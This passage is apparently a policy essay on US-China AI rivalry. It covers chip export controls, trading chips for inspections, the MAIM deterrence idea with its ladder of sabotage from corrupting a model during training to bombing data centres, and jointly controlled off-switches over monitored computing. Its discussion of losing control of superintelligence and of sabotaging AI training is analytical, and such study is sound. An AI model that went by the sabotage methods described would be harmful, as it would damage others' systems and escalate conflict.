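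China can also apply pressure. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A deadline for a minerals deal was approaching again when the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, as Stan (2026) notes in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*.

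### What the two governments control

The November rule closes one of the loopholes McGuire complained about. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide more than 12 million units of computing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other places under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 750 of them. A cluster that size would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations.

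Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and some senators want to review chip licences for China themselves (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

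The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has also handled the AI talks with China, so McGuire's advice to keep chips out of those talks will be hard to follow.

On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The bans would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for national defence. China could also restrict exports of models with two trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), a size some Chinese models already exceed, as Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing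 national security risks*.

China's commerce ministry said that one aim of the draft export controls was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Both governments are trying to keep some dangerous technology from spreading, without having negotiated anything. But under the draft, foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public, and Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so the controls will do little against misuse unless officials apply them before publication.

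### Have the controls worked?

Chip controls have probably slowed China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. AsiaOne says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds.

Chip controls have also encouraged China to replace American chips, which makes the controls less useful as leverage. They hardly came up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards self-sufficiency. In November Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne). If he is right, China still needs American chips, but it has stopped asking for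 relief from the controls and is unlikely to concede much to get it.

The controls have damaged diplomacy less than their critics might expect. In October Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry condemned the order, but in the same statement urged the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but Xi still met Trump. By Bessent's account, the two presidents agreed there to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither accepted a limit on the models his country may build. So China has kept talking under pressure, and has reached an understanding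 on military AI, without giving up any part of its effort to catch up.

Export controls are among the milder security measures for people at home. Data centres have to identify their customers, but those are mostly companies. However, the government put the rule into force before the 60-day public comment period, a shortcut that is easier to defend on national security grounds. The records of who uses which chips, and where, could later help to start an international chip registry. The controls would easily survive a crisis, since governments tighten them when relations get worse. But an agreement that China signed only because it was weak might not last once China grew stronger.

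### Would chips buy safety?

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. The Carnegie Endowment's Scott Singer thinks Washington should reject such an offer, as it did in 2024. He argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the earlier talks failed partly because the Chinese delegation came to get the controls lifted, and that rewarding safety would encourage the same behaviour.

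Chinese researchers have also become more interested in safety without being offered anything in return. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer proposes that the two governments compare testing methods because both need them.

Trading chips for model testing has a basic problem. The United States would gain nothing from the trade if China would test its models anyway. If China would test them only to get the chips, it would have a reason to test them badly once the chips arrived. Washington could not take the chips back, and China could use them to train military models as well as civilian ones.

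A better deal would trade chips for inspections instead of promises. Washington could license chips in batches for named data centres if inspectors could count them and meter their use, and it could stop the next batch if China shut the inspectors out. Under a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries accept inspections and get help with nuclear power. One argument for selling soon is that American chips will be worth less to Beijing once Chinese factories can match them. Washington has already shown that it will sell chips for something less valuable than inspections. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% share of the revenue.

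The history of such trades is mixed. India used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, until it collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The deal had limited work at the sites inspectors could see. A chip deal would have the same weakness if China had undeclared data centres.

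Such a deal would be cooperative, because each government would get something it wanted. It would need no new emergency powers in the United States, but it could harm people in China, because the same chips could analyse footage from police cameras. Measuring the chips' power use would not distinguish this from other work. Washington could exclude the police and their contractors from the sale, though it would struggle to enforce this once the chips were in a shared data centre. A crisis over Taiwan would probably end the deliveries, and China would keep whatever it had already received.

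### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a government whose rival was about to build superintelligence would rather disable the project than wait, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

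A government could respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each government would know that its rival could do this, so neither would make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff would arise even if nobody planned it.

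MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checks the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

| Deterrence needs | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|
| A line that nobody can get around | AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line |
| A way to see when someone crosses it | The evidence is inside a rival's laboratories |
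| A clear statement of the line | *Superintelligence Strategy* gives examples but no precise definition |
| The ability to carry out the threat | Sabotage may only delay a project |
| The will to carry it out | Bombing a data centre could start a war |
| A cost greater than the prize | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
| Leaders who weigh costs and benefits | Fear of losing may make them reckless |

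Hendrycks has suggested that a rival intervene once thousands of AI systems are doing AI research without people. He expects such a project to take months, long enough for the rival to notice and stop it. MIRI replies that the project could go faster, and that waiting until that point to intervene leaves no room for error.

It is also doubtful that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could reach. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a data centre, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept building. A government that wanted to stop its rival would have to threaten something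 worse, which makes the standoff more dangerous.

Other critics focus on what governments can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it. A missile launch is obvious, but a failed training run could result from an attack, a software bug or a bad batch of chips.

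*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence of this kind works only if the leaders on both sides already believe in it. A general who had never heard of the theory might mistake a disabled data centre for the first move in a war. The paper also predicts that the arrangement would be temporary, since better hardware and algorithms would change what governments have to watch. It concedes that an unrestrained race could also cause escalation.

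Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) base their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, on a similar point. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to agree on how they would do it than to let them improvise. This is a good argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but weaker evidence that the standoff would be stable.

History gives some support to the claim that sabotage is the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. But none of those governments could have hit the attackers' homelands with nuclear weapons. China in the 1960s is a closer match because it was a much larger country on its way to becoming a nuclear power. Kennedy's administration considered attacking its nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about helping. The Soviet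 government was not interested, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they attacked Chinese nuclear sites themselves, but again no attack followed.

Events in 2026 give the theory little support either. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack among the capabilities that matter most, and Anthropic's Mythos arguably had it by the spring. According to AsiaOne, China was worried and its companies tried to develop their own versions, so the visible reaction was more racing. However, governments may have carried out undisclosed sabotage, and fully automated research would alarm them more than hacking.

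Mutual fear of sabotage would not be real cooperation, and it would harm rights at home more than export controls do. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for staff vetting and secrecy to protect AI projects, and laboratories that expected an attack would become something like military sites. Similar suspicion led the US Justice Department to begin the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying, in 2018. The department closed it in 2022, after several cases against academics had failed and critics had complained that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. Courts and newspapers would find secret evidence about foreign AI projects even harder to check, and a president could use it to justify an attack.

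A crisis would be the worst time to rely on this kind of deterrence. If a Chinese data centre failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States was responsible, and they might retaliate for an accident.

### Combining threats with joint oversight

Several proposals are meant to make the standoff safer through cooperation between rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals inspect them. It also raises the idea of jointly controlled off-switches, which would let a government stop a project without attacking it.

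MIRI considers the argument for inspections circular. A government is supposed to get them by threatening sabotage, but it can't make a precise threat until it can see what its rival is doing. MIRI would avoid this problem by drawing the line much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see and disrupt. It would also combine threats with rewards, such as a share in the benefits of AI. Everyone would have to give up or postpone some of those benefits under this approach.

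A more ambitious design would put most of the world's advanced computing power in a few monitored sites under an international body. The body or any member could halt dangerous work there. This comes closest to real cooperation because all members would run the system together under the same limits. So far no major power has offered to give up control of its data centres.

Deciding who may press the switch is hard. Suppose ten members can each stop the machines alone, and each has a 5% chance in any year of doing so by mistake or for advantage. The chance of at least one wrongful halt is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40% a year. If two members must agree, and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 9%. But if the only members are the United States and China, requiring both to agree would let a country that cheats veto its own punishment. Each would need its own switch and would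 have to trust the other not to use theirs during a trade dispute or a war.

Shared control could reduce the secrecy that pure deterrence encourages, because governments would learn more from inspectors and less from spies. It would also give a small group a great deal of power. If hospitals and newspapers ran their software on the same machines as an AI project, halting that project could shut them down too. The body in control would need narrow powers set out in public law, and people it harmed would need a court that could overrule it. China would be very unlikely to accept such a court.

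### Pushing a rival towards a shared gain

Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would instead use pressure to move a rival towards an outcome that benefits both sides. His essay *Coercive Cooperation* proposes using AI to design strong defences for both powers. He argues that leaders' doubts about whether this can work are only one obstacle. Their armed forces also plan to win wars, and each government expects the other to exploit any concession. He thinks pressure from one government could push the other past these obstacles.

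Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat, such as "We will bomb your data centre", is a promise to punish, and the rival may doubt that anyone will carry it out. A warning, such as "if we both keep racing, one of us may lose control", describes what will happen anyway, so the side giving it has nothing to carry out. It is also less insulting. Drexler would back warnings with published analysis that the other side's experts could check, and he would welcome the same pressure in return. Arms companies would have less reason to resist, because they would get the contracts for the new defences.

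This use of pressure has the most cooperative aims, but one of its steps could undo the rest. Drexler writes that a government that understands the offer and still refuses it may be showing hostile intent, and that a military build-up would then be a natural response. But a government could also refuse because it doubted that the defences would work. If China rejected an American plan and the United States then built up its military, Beijing would see the build-up as punishment and the earlier warning as a threat.

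Strong defences could also require intrusive monitoring. Drexler gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes to prevent an engineered pandemic. He admits that this suggests "dystopian prospects" and proposes systems that reveal only what an inspector needs to know. Screening orders for dangerous DNA could work that way. A system able to intervene anywhere would need much stronger legal limits, especially if officials could expand its powers in an emergency.

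Ronald Reagan made a similar offer in the 1980s, when he promised to share a planned shield against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union so that both countries would be safe. At their summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share its milking machines. The United States now refuses to sell China its best chips, so China would have a similar reason to doubt an offer of shared defences.
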